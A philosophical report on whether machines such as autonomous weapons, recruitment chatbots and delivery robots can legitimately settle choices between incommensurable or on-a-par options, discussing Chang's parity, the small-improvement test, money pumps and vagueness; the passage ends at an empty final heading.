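# Whether machines may choose between options that have no common measure: autonomous weapons, recruitment chatbots and delivery robots

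## What it means for options to have no common measure

Some machines make choices that people used to make. An autonomous weapon, once a person has activated it, selects its own targets. A recruitment chatbot questions job applicants and screens out some of them. A delivery robot picks a route through a town. Each may face options that cannot be measured on a single scale. The weapon may have to weigh civilian lives against military advantage, the chatbot a scholar's record against an engineer's, and the robot a quick route against one that avoids a crowded pavement. In *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Robotic Choices*, Laitinen and Sahlgren (2022), two philosophers at Tampere University, ask what all three machines should do when neither option is better and the two are not equal either.

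### Incommensurable, incomparable, hard

The terminology is inconsistent, so this report calls two things *incommensurable* when they lack a common unit of measurement. The idea comes from Greek mathematics. The Pythagoreans found that no ratio of whole numbers gives the diagonal of a square whose side is 1. Yet the diagonal is obviously longer than the side, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007) points out. Values, like these lengths, can be ranked without a common unit. A lifetime achievement adds more to a person's well-being than a slice of apple pie does, even though no unit measures both contributions.

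*Incomparable* is a stronger term than *incommensurable*. Two options are incomparable when neither is better, they are not equal, and no other comparison holds between them with respect to what matters in the choice. Incomparable options are always incommensurable, because a shared scale would allow a comparison. But incommensurable options can still be comparable, as in the example of the square.

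A *hard choice* is one in which neither option is better and the two are not equal either. Philosophers have attributed hard choices to ignorance, incomparability, vague language, and a fourth relation besides "better", "worse" and "equal". The definition is deliberately neutral among these explanations.

Few authors keep these meanings apart. The Oxford philosopher Ruth Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, counted six uses of "incommensurable" in the literature on value alone. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, applies the word to exactly the cases that the previous paragraph called hard choices. *Ethics2vec* (2025), a technical paper on aligning automatic agents with human preferences, explains incommensurability as the idea that some values cannot be "compared or measured objectively", which combines two meanings. Chang usually uses "hard choice" in a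 sense that includes her own explanation of why such choices are hard. Readers need to know what an author means by these terms before agreeing or disagreeing.

One thing can be better than another only in some respect. Chang compares values with sticks. A stick can be longer or heavier than another, but it makes no sense to call it simply "greater". A comparison of value likewise needs a *covering value*, the value in terms of which the options are compared, such as merit for a particular job. A covering value may lack an everyday name, and it may even be a bare list. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, accepts "goodness as a career", which stands for salary, interest, congenial colleagues, time for family and whatever else matters. The result of a comparison can change with the covering value. For example, two careers might be incomparable in the sense of purpose they give but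 easy to compare in financial security.

When no covering value applies to two options, it makes no sense to ask which is better. The number 54, for example, is neither tastier nor less tasty than the colour green. Laitinen and Sahlgren think such cases are rare, and they name recruitment and delivery routes among the choices where a covering value is normally available. That seems right. Their examples here do not include targeting, where it is less obvious what value a commander would use to compare dead civilians with a captured bridge.

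### Alex and Connie

Sahlgren and Laitinen's *Computing Apples and Oranges* describes a technology company that wants to hire an ethicist. The covering value is "hiring-worthiness", meaning the mix of skills and merits that would make someone good at this job. An initial screening leaves three candidates. Alex and Bill are academic philosophers whose papers on the ethics of technology are often cited. Connie trained in computer science and has worked on ethical development at leading technology firms. The recruiters use a machine-learning system to get a precise ranking, and it places Alex slightly above Bill, perhaps because Alex has published one more paper. That ranking raises no difficulty, but the recruiters wonder whether a ranking of Alex and Connie would mean anything.

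Suppose the recruiters study both files and judge that neither person is more hiring-worthy. It is tempting to conclude that the two are tied. The *small-improvement test* checks whether they really are:

1. Alex is neither better nor worse than Connie.
2. Give Alex one more publication and call the result Alex+. Alex+ is better than Alex.
3. Alex+ is still not better than Connie. One paper does not settle a choice between a scholar and an engineer.
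4. If Alex and Connie were equal, anyone better than Alex would also be better than Connie, so Alex+ would be better than Connie. Step 3 rules that out. Alex and Connie are therefore not equal.

One extra paper would have decided between Alex and Bill if their records had been equally good, but it does not decide between Alex and Connie.

Versions of the test are older than the debate about machines. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds a hint of it in Leonard Savage's 1954 work and a full version in a 1958 discussion by Duncan Luce, who credited Howard Raiffa. Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, cites empirical work by Messerli and Reuter suggesting that people do make judgments in the pattern the test describes.

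Still, steps 1 and 3 are judgments about particular candidates, and the recruiters could be wrong. Chang's 2002 paper contains a more abstract version that avoids this problem. It compares a career in law with one in philosophy and varies only the lawyer's salary. If the salary is high enough, law is the better career, and if it is low enough, law is the worse one. The argument assumes that a single dollar can never change law from worse than philosophy to better. At some salary, then, law must be neither better nor worse, because otherwise a one-dollar raise would make that change. The careers can't be exactly equal at that salary either, because then fifty cents more would make law better and fifty cents less would make it worse, and those two salaries are only a dollar apart. Someone who believes that a correct ranking always exists has to accept that somewhere on the scale a single dollar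 does change law from worse to better.

### The chaining argument

The test rules out some ways Alex and Connie could compare, but it doesn't settle how they do compare. Joseph Raz, whose choice between life as a lawyer and life as a clarinettist is a standard example, thought the options in such cases were incomparable. If Raz is right, nothing in the two files could justify hiring one of them over the other.

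Chang disagrees, and her reason is the *chaining argument*. Consider Mozart and Michelangelo, with creativity as the covering value. Neither seems more creative, and a slightly more creative Michelangelo would not change that. Now imagine Talentlessi, a very bad composer. Michelangelo is more creative than Talentlessi. Nobody hesitates over this, although one is a sculptor and the other writes music. Next, improve Talentlessi by one small step in one respect, say a slightly better ear for melody. Could so slight a change turn two comparable artists into incomparable ones? Chang thinks not. Repeat the step often enough and Talentlessi becomes Mozart. If comparability survives every step, Michelangelo and Mozart are comparable after all. (The composer is how Laitinen and Sahlgren tell it. In Chang's 2002 paper Talentlessi is a bad sculptor at the far end of a series that begins with Michelangelo,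 and the comparison is with Mozart. Nothing hangs on the difference.)

Sahlgren and Laitinen also apply the argument to the ethicist's job. Don is another philosopher, clearly weaker than Alex in publications, work experience and everything else that counts. Connie is better than Don. Enough small improvements would make Don a candidate just like Alex, so Connie and Alex must be comparable.

Chang's argument depends on the claim that a small change in one respect cannot make comparable options incomparable. She does not argue that because Connie compares with Don, and Don with Alex, Connie must compare with Alex. She admits that her claim holds only where the things that matter can trade off against one another. Some economists deny that anyone can compare one person's well-being with another's, so they rank outcomes by the Pareto rule, under which an outcome is better only if somebody gains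 and nobody loses. Suppose Ann's well-being is 10 and Ben's is 9 in one outcome, while Ann's is 9 and Ben's is 10 in the other. The rule cannot compare these outcomes. If Ann's 9 rises to 10, the second outcome becomes better, so one small change has switched the pair from incomparable to comparable.

This restriction matters most for weapons. Someone who holds that no amount of military advantage can be traded off against civilian lives has no reason to accept the chaining argument there. The argument is easier to accept in hiring, since recruiters balance publications against experience all the time.

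The logic of the chaining argument may also be faulty. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, argues that it illicitly exploits the vagueness of "comparable with", just as the paradox of the heap exploits the vagueness of "heap". A million grains of sand make a heap, and removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, yet by repeating that step one can "prove" that a single grain is a heap. Chang had anticipated this objection and replied that a vague property such as baldness comes in degrees, whereas two things are either comparable or not. But she was not certain that this reply was decisive, and Elson thinks it fails.

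The chain may well be weaker than Chang needs, but its bottom link looks secure. Connie is better than Don, so the difference between academia and industry does not by itself prevent anyone from comparing a philosopher with a computer scientist. The usual complaint about comparing apples and oranges is too broad, because it would rule out this comparison too.

### Parity

If the chaining argument works, Alex and Connie are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equal. Some fourth relation must then hold between them. Chang calls this relation *parity* and describes such options as *on a par*.

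*Hard Choices* explains the relation through kinds of difference. One option is better than another when the difference between them has some size and favours it, as when lemon sorbet is compared with mud for tastiness. Two options are equal when the difference is zero, as when the sorbet is compared with itself. Sorbet and apple pie do differ, one being tart and cold and the other sweet and warm, but the difference favours neither. Chang holds that this happens when two things differ greatly in quality but are in the same neighbourhood of value overall. When their overall values are too far apart, one is better, so a thimbleful of sorbet is worse than a generous slice of pie, and a large enough improvement in Alex's record would make Alex better than Connie even though one more paper does not.

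Some philosophers doubt that parity is a new relation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Joshua Gert and Erik Carlson have argued that it can be defined using only the three familiar relations. Wlodek Rabinowicz defines two options as on a par when it is rationally permissible to prefer either one to the other.

On any of these accounts, parity is not *transitive*, unlike betterness and equality. If A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C, and the same holds for equality. But Alex is on a par with Connie, and Connie is on a par with Alex+, even though Alex+ is better than Alex, having the same record plus a paper.

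This is a problem for any system that gives each candidate a single score. If equal scores represent parity, Alex and Connie must have the same score, and so must Connie and Alex+. Alex and Alex+ then have the same score, although Alex+ should score higher. Treating scores within 0.05 of each other as on a par does not solve the problem, because Alex and Alex+ would probably fall within that margin too. Laitinen and Sahlgren conclude that training data would have to present parity as a feature of pairs. They compare it to love, because separate lists of facts about A and B cannot settle whether A loves B.

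Tie-breaking also works differently when options are on a par. If two candidates are equal on everything except salary demands, the one who asks for less is the better hire. On Chang's theory, the same reasoning doesn't hold for Alex and Connie, because two options can be on a par in every respect but one, with one option slightly better in that last respect, and still be on a par overall.

*The Parity Model*, the Oxford Faculty of Law's short account of Chang's proposal for AI, gives two differently qualified job candidates as an everyday example of options on a par. In *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview with the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, Chang called forcing a ranking on such options a kind of "value distortion", and said that acting on the distortion at scale becomes misalignment, the failure of AI systems to act on human values. How much that should worry an employer depends partly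 on whether parity exists. Many philosophers doubt that it does, but the small-improvement test does not depend on it.

### What a hard choice is not

A hard choice stays hard even when the relevant information is in. A recruiter who has not yet checked a candidate's references may also not know whom to prefer, but a phone call may fix that. Chang describes a philosophy department that must compare two candidates, Aye and Bea, on the talent their writings have shown so far. After reading the work, gathering opinions from around the world and arguing at length, the committee concludes that neither shows more talent. Wang makes the same point with a famous case from Jean-Paul Sartre, whose student had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his mother. Even if the student knew exactly how much he would contribute to the war and how miserable his mother would be, the choice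 seems no easier. A philosopher can still insist that a correct ranking exists and that the student has missed it, but that is a theory of why the choice is hard and needs its own argument.

Moral disagreement also differs from a hard choice, because it takes at least two people, whereas a recruiter can face a hard choice alone. Wang imagines ethicists who agree, with complete certainty, on the values an AI system should serve and who also agree that no single set of exact weights for those values is correct. Some of their choices are still hard, even though they have nothing left to dispute. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) uses the term differently. It reinterprets Chang's notion for a setting of many stakeholders with different interests and unequal power, which makes every hard choice political. Such conflicts matter greatly for who should decide,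 but the small-improvement test does not detect them.

High stakes do not make a choice hard in this sense either. A pilot who can crash-land in an empty field or on a full school has an easy decision, even though the stakes are enormous. A choice with low stakes can also be hard. Wang's example is a choice of holiday between Barcelona, which has Gaudí's architecture, and Lisbon, which is cheaper. A slightly lower price in Lisbon might not settle the choice. Chang extends the point to hairstyles and toaster ovens, and a delivery robot's choice of street could also be hard in this sense.

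### Two questions about legitimacy

Asking whether a machine may *legitimately* make such a choice means asking both whether this way of choosing is permissible and whether the machine has the right to choose.

An obvious question about such choices is whether it is permissible to settle them by tossing a coin. Chang, in *Human in the Loop!*, argues that when options are uncertain, incomparable or indeterminate, nothing in how they relate to one another forbids choosing at random, but that in a hard choice, how the options relate never makes it permissible to flip a coin. She thinks a person can do better by committing to one option and so creating a reason for it. Wang would toss a coin to choose between Lisbon and Barcelona, but not to decide for Sartre's student. The question matters a great deal for machines because software can easily pick at random.

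Being competent to make a choice does not give someone the right to make it. Laitinen and Sahlgren observe that only the chairperson can run a meeting, however well somebody else might do it. They add that a person who designs a faulty voting machine exercises power over the result of an election but has no authority to decide it.

Having the right to make a choice is separate from making it well. A recruiter from a rival firm could weigh Alex against Connie carefully but would have no right to decide whom this company hires. The company's own head of hiring does have that right, and would misuse it by choosing the candidate with the shorter surname. The delivery robot's owner seems clearly entitled to set its route when the route affects nobody else. When it does affect other people, Laitinen and Sahlgren suggest that they should perhaps have a say as well.

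## The view that there is always a correct ranking to find

Perhaps the recruiters have trouble choosing between Alex and Connie only because they don't yet know which is the better hire, or whether the two are exactly equal. Donald Regan, an American philosopher and legal scholar, holds that for any two options, either one is better or they are exactly equal. Chang's *Introduction* to a 1997 collection of essays calls his defence of this view "tenacious", though Chang rejects the view. If Regan is right, no choice is strictly hard, and some only look hard because people know too little.

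Regan also defends a stronger claim than a machine would need. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks a single common value ranks the options in every conflict of values. Recruitment software could do its job if hiring-worthiness ranked the candidates for a particular post, even if that value didn't also rank friendship against justice.

Some defenders of complete rankings appeal to language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which mentions Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl, describes one such argument, that it is a truth of logic that one of any two things is at least as tall, as kind or as good as the other. On this view, "more worthy of being hired" would work the same way as "taller".

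*Epistemicists* instead attribute the difficulty of comparing such options to our ignorance. Their name comes from a theory of vagueness on which an exact number of hairs separates bald people from everyone else, although no one can discover that number. An epistemicist about value likewise accepts that one particular dollar of salary tips the balance from a career in philosophy to one in law, although we can't find out which dollar it is.

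This view fits the small-improvement test well, as a comparison with two suitcases shows. If you lift one in each hand, you may be unable to tell which is heavier, even after someone slips a paperback into the left one. One of them is still heavier, or they weigh the same, so your uncertainty doesn't show that they stand in some strange relation. Likewise, the recruiters may have moved too quickly from "we can't see that either is better" to "neither is better". If Connie is in fact slightly better than Alex+, step 1 of the test is false and there is no puzzle. The view also explains why a large enough improvement always settles the matter, just as anyone would notice an extra ten kilos in one suitcase.

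On this view, ranking software could measure candidates much as a luggage scale weighs suitcases. It could process every file equally thoroughly and average the judgments of hundreds of recruiters, which would cancel some of their individual errors. But an engineer can calibrate a luggage scale against known weights, whereas the software's examples would come from recruiters who, by the epistemicist's own account, cannot tell who is better in these cases. The company could not fully check the rankings against later performance either, because it sees only how the person it hired turned out. If Regan is right, there is a correct ranking, but whether the software can find it remains an open question.

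### The money pump

One argument for believing in a ranking that nobody can see is based on what may happen to an agent without one. *Completeness* is the assumption that, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. If neither is true of some pair, the agent has a *preferential gap* between those options.

Elliott Thornley, in *There are no coherence theorems*, imagines an agent that has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and still has none when a dollar is added to the egg. Suppose the agent owns the egg and the dollar, and a trader offers the album for both. The agent may accept, since it has no preference against the swap. The trader then offers the egg, without the dollar, for the album, and the agent may accept that too. It now has the egg it started with and is a dollar poorer. This is a *money pump*, and Thornley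 credits the simple version to Chang.

Software could end up with a worse option in the same way, even without a trader. Suppose a recruitment program compares candidates two at a time, keeps the winner, and tosses a coin when neither is better. Connie beats Alex+ on one toss, and Alex beats Connie on the next. The program recommends Alex, although Alex+, who is strictly better, was on the shortlist.

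Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, concedes that the simple pump does not force anyone to lose. The agent might refuse the second swap, and the trader would then have exchanged an egg for an album at no profit. So he builds a pump that does force the loss. It works on a cautious agent that knows every offer in advance and avoids any choice that might turn out worse than the alternative and could not turn out better. With the egg and album in place of Gustafsson's apple and orange, the agent starts with the egg and faces these offers in turn:

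1. Pay one dollar, keep the egg, and hear no more offers.
2. Failing that, pay two dollars, keep the egg, and hear no more offers.
3. Failing that, swap the egg for the album.
4. Failing that, either keep the egg for free or swap it for the album and pay a dollar.

The agent reasons backwards from the last choice, which is between the egg and the album less a dollar. It has a gap between these, so it might choose either. If it turned down the free swap, it could therefore end up with the album less a dollar, and could not get anything it prefers to the album, so it would take the free swap. The two-dollar offer is then a choice between the album and the egg less two dollars. The agent has a gap here too, so it might choose either. If it turned down the one-dollar offer, it could therefore end up with the egg less two dollars, and could not get anything it prefers to the egg less one dollar.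 So it pays a dollar straight away, although it could have kept the egg for nothing by refusing every trade.

Thornley replies that the agent can follow a rule of never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. An agent that has refused the free album will not then pay a dollar for it, and one that has refused to pay one dollar for the egg will not pay two. The rule therefore makes it safe to refuse the opening offer. It never makes the agent act against a preference, provided that the agent's strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the offers. The recruitment program can follow the rule by keeping a record that Alex+ lost only on a coin toss.

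Gustafsson thinks this kind of looking back is a mistake. It is like finishing a bad meal because you have paid for it. By the time the agent reaches a later choice, the option it gave up is gone, and only the options still available should guide it.

That has some force as a claim about perfect rationality. It matters much less to a programmer, who can store the rejected options and write the rule in a few lines so that the program no longer loses the dollar. Thornley is in any case disputing a prediction, common in AI safety, that sufficiently advanced artificial agents will have complete preferences. Gustafsson argues for a different claim, that rationality requires complete preferences.

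A bigger problem with using the money pump to support Regan is that it is at most an argument for having some complete ranking, while Regan needs a correct one. An agent can escape the pump by ranking either the egg or the album above the other. Gustafsson compares a complete set of preferences to a calculator, which doesn't store every sum but has a procedure for producing one when asked. But a badly programmed calculator also produces a number every time, so a procedure that always produces a ranking may not produce the correct one.

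Rational choice does not obviously require a complete ranking. In *Small amendment arguments*, van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) examine several variants of the small-improvement test and conclude that none of them necessarily reveals a problem for rational choice. They add that such a problem arguably arises only if the underlying ranking is complete.

### The argument from risk

Almost everything we do risks sacrificing one value for another. A reader replying to McCay's *Apples, Oranges, and AGI*, a post on incomparable values as an obstacle to AI safety, argued that anyone who really could not compare the values would be paralysed. People do make such choices, and their choices seem to imply an exchange rate between the values. Suppose a delivery robot can save a minute by using a crowded pavement, but this adds a one-in-a-million risk of knocking somebody over. An operator who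 goes by expected value and permits the shortcut is treating a knocked-down pedestrian as no worse than a million lost minutes.

People's choices are weaker evidence of a correct ranking than they seem. Wang notes that under the economic theory of revealed preference, an economist who sees a shopper take three apples and four oranges, when five apples and two oranges were equally affordable, can assign the first bundle a higher utility. But the theory assumes that any two options can be ranked, so it could never detect a pair that has no ranking. A delivery robot's operator might permit a shortcut on Monday and forbid it on Tuesday without having in mind any rate for trading one value against another. Even an operator who chose consistently could be using the wrong rate.

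The same reader argues, as a kind of wager, that if only comparable values give you a reason to act, you should act as though values are comparable whenever you think they might be. But a recruiter who suspects that Alex and Connie are comparable still has to work out which of them to hire.

A more rigorous argument comes from Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024), in *Share the Sugar*. They suppose that a life as an artist and a life as a banker are incomparable, and that an extra $1,000 in the artist's salary would not change this. A coin toss then decides the lives of two people:

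| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | First person an artist, second a banker | First person a banker, second an artist |
| Lottery 2 | Both artists, each with the extra $1,000 | Both bankers |

Lottery 2 seems better, because it gives each person the same even chance of either career as Lottery 1, but with more money in the artist's life. Yet if the two lives are incomparable, no outcome in the second row is better than any outcome in the first. Tarsney and colleagues find it very plausible that one lottery can be better than another only if at least one of its possible outcomes is better than at least one of the other's. This principle, which they call *Negative Dominance*, implies that Lottery 2 is not better. They suggest resolving the conflict by rejecting the claim that the two lives are incomparable.

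The coin toss improves on an older puzzle by Caspar Hare. Somebody hides the egg in one closed box and the album in another, and you don't know which is where. A dollar lies on top of the left box. Wherever the egg is, you do not prefer the left box and its dollar to the right box. Yet the left box and its dollar give you the same chances as the right box plus a dollar. Francis and Gustafsson, in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, argue that in such cases you ought to prefer the option with the better chances. Rabinowicz, in *Incommensurability Meets Risk*, also holds that an action can be better even if its outcome would not be better in any state of the world. A believer in incomparability can accept all this without giving up Negative Dominance, because the egg with a dollar is better than the egg without one, whereas the two-person case has no such pair of outcomes.

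The believer can instead reject Negative Dominance, which Tarsney and colleagues regard as the most natural response, or keep it and give up something else. Lederman has constructed a consistent theory that keeps Negative Dominance but abandons Independence, the axiom of expected utility theory on which mixing two options with the same chance of a third never changes your preference between them. Either way, the believer has to give up something that Regan can keep. This is a better advantage for his view than the one the money pump gives it, but it doesn't show where Connie belongs on the list.

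### Vague rankings and clumpy ones

Someone can hold that "better", "worse" and "equal" are the only relations without assuming that there is always an exact answer to discover. John Broome, an Oxford philosopher, thinks vagueness explains the apparent exceptions. He compares the clarinettist's career with a range of legal careers, from dismal to splendid. Law is clearly worse at one end and clearly better at the other. In the middle is a zone where it is neither true nor false that law is better, just as it may be neither true nor false that a man with thinning hair is bald. Broome thinks the facts themselves give no answer in this zone, whereas an epistemicist thinks there is an answer that we cannot know.

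Broome's argument relies on what he calls the collapsing principle, which implies that if it is false that music is better than law, and not false that law is better than music, then law is better. Suppose that both claims were plainly false for some block of legal careers, as the small-improvement test implies. Since "better" is vague, there would be borderline careers at the edge of the block, for which "music is better" is false but "law is better" is neither true nor false. But law would then be better according to the collapsing principle, so "law is better" would be true and these careers would not be borderline. He concludes that there can be no such block.

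The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports many counterexamples to the principle, including one from Elson, and says they weaken Broome's argument. Elson still favours the vagueness account because it assumes less. Everyone already agrees that some words are vague, so if vagueness can explain the hard cases, there is no need to add incomparability or parity.

Vagueness also offers a solution to the coin-toss puzzle. Whatever numbers are assigned to the two careers, Lottery 2 has the higher average value, as long as the extra $1,000 counts for something and the values of the two lives add up. Lottery 2 can therefore be definitely better even though none of its outcomes is definitely better than an outcome of Lottery 1, which is why Tarsney and colleagues say that rejecting Negative Dominance comes most naturally to people who hold this kind of view.

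Nien-hê Hsieh proposes instead that some covering values are *clumpy*, meaning that they sort options into grades and all the options within a grade are equal. A university that awards only first-, second- and third-class degrees treats its graduates this way. If hiring-worthiness is clumpy, Alex, Alex+ and Connie might all count as "strong" and so be equal. The additional paper would then make Alex+ better published than Alex but not more hiring-worthy, so step 2 of the small-improvement test would fail.

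Clumps are easy to work with but hard to justify. One more paper was supposed to make Alex a better hire than Bill, and putting them in the same clump discards that information. At the top of a grade, one more paper lifts a candidate above Connie, but lower down it changes nothing. A company can draw the boundaries wherever it likes, but it can't easily show that merit for the job really has boundaries there.

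These accounts require different software. If Regan is right, the program should output a *total order*, which gives Alex, Alex+ and Connie definite places and allows ties only between exact equals. It could also legitimately give a probability, say a 60 per cent chance that Connie is better than Alex. If the vagueness account is right, that probability would be misleading, because there is no unknown fact to estimate. The program should instead rank Alex+ above Alex and mark Connie's position relative to both as indeterminate, perhaps showing how it changes with the weight given to publications. If Hsieh is right, the program should list all three under one grade in no particular order.

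### Two desserts

Ignorance is a less convincing explanation when the chooser is the final authority on what matters. In *Hard Choices*, Chang returns to lemon sorbet and apple pie, and asks only which tastes better to you right now. You try both and judge that neither tastes better. Then you add whipped cream to the pie, which definitely improves it, and judge that it still doesn't taste better than the sorbet. It is hard to see what further information you could be missing. Chang makes the same point about choosing between a week of severe pain and a year of moderate headaches, based only on which you judge would hurt more.

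Chang allows that such judgments have a margin of error, and suggests adding two dollops and some cinnamon if one dollop falls within it. An epistemicist should reply that pie with cream is easy to compare to plain pie because they are so alike, but that the margin may be much larger when comparing pie to sorbet. The cream could therefore improve the pie by more than the small margin but less than the large one. Likewise, you can know that the paperback made the left suitcase heavier and still not know which suitcase weighs more.

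The reply is less convincing about taste, though. A suitcase has a weight whatever anyone thinks of it, but it is odd to say that sorbet tastes better to you when you have tasted both desserts carefully and can't tell that it does. You would have to be wrong about your own pleasure in a way that no amount of tasting could reveal. The dessert case therefore counts against the claim that ignorance explains every apparent hard choice. It counts for less in hiring, where recruiters can't settle whether Connie would do the job well by consulting their own feelings.

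Clumpiness explains this case less well than epistemicism does. If the cream makes the pie tastier, then pie with cream and plain pie belong to different grades, so the sorbet cannot be equal to both. On the vagueness account, it can be indeterminate whether the pie or the sorbet is tastier. Chang objects that this makes the choice too easy, since you could then rationally settle it any way you liked, but that seems about right for a dessert.

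### False precision

Chang also mocks the idea of exact units of value, asking whether the intellectual satisfaction of philosophy can be 1.18 times as great as the financial security of law, or greater by ten "flourishons". Her objection applies to anyone who scores candidates and treats the gaps between scores as meaningful, but a total order has no units. Someone can believe that Connie is better than Alex without believing that she is better by any particular amount, just as they can know that a square's diagonal is longer than its side even though no unit measures both in whole numbers.

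The more serious objection is to how a program gets its ranking. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that people who supply preference data for aligning AI systems generally have to pick one of two alternatives and cannot answer that the two are incomparable. The paper calls this procedure flawed from the start and adds that forcing a choice can make a fully rational person look less than rational. *Choices without preferences* (2025), an article in *Psychological Review*, calls completeness, the assumption that any two options can be compared, "neither normatively compelling nor psychologically plausible".

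An epistemicist can defend forced choices by arguing that someone who has no idea which suitcase is heavier may still guess right slightly more often than chance, so thousands of such guesses would reveal the answer. That defence works only if one suitcase is heavier. A program trained on forced choices can learn to rank Alex and Connie whether or not a correct ranking exists, so an employer can't treat its ranking as evidence that Regan is right.

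## The view that only a person can settle a hard choice

Suppose Regan is wrong, and nothing about Alex or Connie makes either the better hire. The recruiters must still fill the post. Chang argues that they can commit to one candidate and so create a reason to choose that person. If she is right, and machines cannot commit to anything, some choices will need a person however good the software becomes.

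### Creating a reason

Most reasons are what *Hard Choices* calls *given reasons*, which come from facts about the options or about what a person happens to want. A *will-based reason* comes from the person's act of will. The same fact can supply both. For example, the intellectual excitement of philosophy is a given reason to become a philosopher, and if you commit to that excitement, it becomes a will-based reason too. You may then have more reason to choose philosophy than law, even though the given reasons left the two careers on a par.

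For Sartre's student, the given reasons did not settle whether he should stay with his mother or join the Free French. On Chang's theory, he could put himself behind his mother's need for him or behind the liberation of France, and so give himself most reason to stay or to go. Wang does not rely on this theory of reasons but agrees that by deliberating his way to a decision, the student would remake himself and give the decision a weight that a coin toss could not.

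When you commit to something, you use what philosophers call a *normative power*, the ability to create reasons or duties by an act such as promising. If you promise to collect a friend's dry cleaning, the friend has to accept the promise, and it binds you because of a general principle that people should keep their promises. Nobody else has to accept a commitment, and the commitment is itself the source of the reason. It is also easy to undo. You can commit to building a life with George, who was only a fling until now, and change your mind a moment later.

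Chang argues for will-based reasons in three steps. First, she says, committing is willing something to be a reason, and is not a kind of believing, wanting or planning. Second, such willing presupposes that it can succeed, much as stipulating a new word's meaning presupposes that the word can come to mean it. Third, it is implausible that its success depends on a principle outside the will. A sceptic will probably object to the second step, because presupposing that something can succeed does not show that it can. People who make a wish at a well also act as though it might work. Perhaps the student who "commits" to his mother has only come to want something more than he did before, which would change his given reasons without creating a new kind of reason.

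Chang lets reasons that people create at will decide a choice only when the given reasons are on a par. This is her answer to the objection that people could create a reason to commit murder. She thinks followers of Kant who make the will the source of all practical reasons cannot answer it so easily. But she also thinks that if every reason were given, being rational would just mean finding out what the reasons require and obeying them.

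A person can also *drift* into an option instead of committing to it. Someone might become a lawyer because it is the easiest path or because it will please their parents, without putting themselves behind either consideration. According to *Hard Choices*, drifting is rational because it does not go against the given reasons. In her interview with Cherwell, Chang said only that it "would be a shame".

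### Goodman's argument

Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, uses Chang's theory to argue that there are choices AI can't make and shouldn't make. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Some choices are hard because the options are on a par.
2. Machine learning needs an *objective function*, which reduces everything good and bad about a result to a single number.
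3. One number can only be greater than, less than or equal to another, so an objective function cannot represent two options as on a par.
4. AI therefore cannot resolve a hard choice.
5. Nor should people ask it to.

Regan would reject premise 1. Premise 2 describes the two main kinds of machine learning that Goodman discusses. In supervised learning, the number measures how far the system's predictions are from the right answers. In reinforcement learning, it is a reward that the system learns to maximise. The computer scientist Rich Sutton has proposed that every goal can be understood as maximising such a reward, and Goodman thinks hard choices show that he is wrong.

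Watching people choose would not solve the problem either. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley, has proposed machines that begin unsure of what people value and learn it from their behaviour. But if a person forms a preference only when they commit to an option, their earlier behaviour can't reveal it. Goodman supports this with research by the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, who report that people often construct their preferences when asked about them. People can even favour one thing when choosing between two and the other when putting a price on each.

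One response to premise 2 is to give the system several scores and never combine them. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that this only postpones weighing them against each other. That seems right for a machine that has to act. A delivery robot with separate scores for speed and safety still has to choose a route when one is faster and another is safer.

But developers can score a system's performance with a single number without scoring the options it compares, so a numerical training objective doesn't restrict the system to verdicts of "better", "worse" and "equal". Developers train a language model partly by reducing its errors in predicting text, and the trained model can still write a paragraph explaining that neither law nor philosophy is the better career. Wang points out that the most advanced models can do this, and that Goodman published before the launch of ChatGPT. Wang doubts,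 however, that such a model is really choosing between careers.

The step from 3 to 4 has a bigger gap. A coin cannot represent parity, yet people often settle choices by tossing one, so "resolve" must mean more than "select". Goodman means that a rational agent facing a hard choice has to generate the reason that decides it. Step 4 therefore depends much more on the claim that machines cannot create will-based reasons than on the mathematics of objective functions, because a machine that represented parity perfectly would still need something like a will to resolve a hard choice.

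### From "cannot" to "should not"

Goodman moves from step 4 to step 5 while discussing which definition of fairness a hiring algorithm should use. He thinks several conflicting definitions are on a par, so people have to commit to one. He says some hard choices also commit us to a view of what matters to us, and that delegating those to AI is "not only impossible, it is unconscionable".

If machines cannot commit, nobody can delegate a commitment to them, so there is no need to forbid it. People can still delegate the selection of an option, and nothing in steps 1 to 4 makes that wrong. Goodman needs a further premise, that somebody ought to commit. He appeals to the narrator of Albert Camus's *The Stranger*, who drifts into murder, and to Hannah Arendt's remarks on people who went along with the Nazis without conviction. These examples don't support the premise, because murder is not on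 a par with leaving someone alone. The given reasons against murder are decisive, so anyone who drifts into it acts against them. When two options really are on a par, drifting is rational on Chang's own theory, so the step fails as it stands.

In *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?*, Kozlovski (2023) reaches a similar conclusion without claiming that the task is impossible. Kozlovski says that an algorithm that told you whether to become a musician or an accountant would be easy to build, but that by following it you would give up the power to shape who you are. Kozlovski compares people making ordinary decisions to detectives looking for the right answer, and people making hard choices to authors. High stakes alone don't make a choice unsuitable for AI, since people already let software trade shares and help decide who gets a loan.

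This is a better argument for "should not", though it covers fewer cases than Goodman's conclusion does. It is most persuasive when the choice is about your own life. Kozlovski extends it to companies, which may have to decide whether they stand for teamwork or individual efficiency. A technology firm hiring its first ethicist might well be deciding what sort of firm to be, but a supermarket adding one more checkout worker to hundreds probably isn't. The owner of a delivery robot loses almost no authorship when the robot picks between two streets.

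Chang's comparison with parents, in the Cherwell interview, suggests that the harm may also come from delegating too often. Parents may steer a child towards medicine, a particular city and a particular spouse, and each may be a good option. Delegating one choice would do little damage of this kind, but a child who always goes along with the parents becomes the person they had in mind. Chang thinks it would be worse to let AI take the parents' place.

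### Stopping to ask

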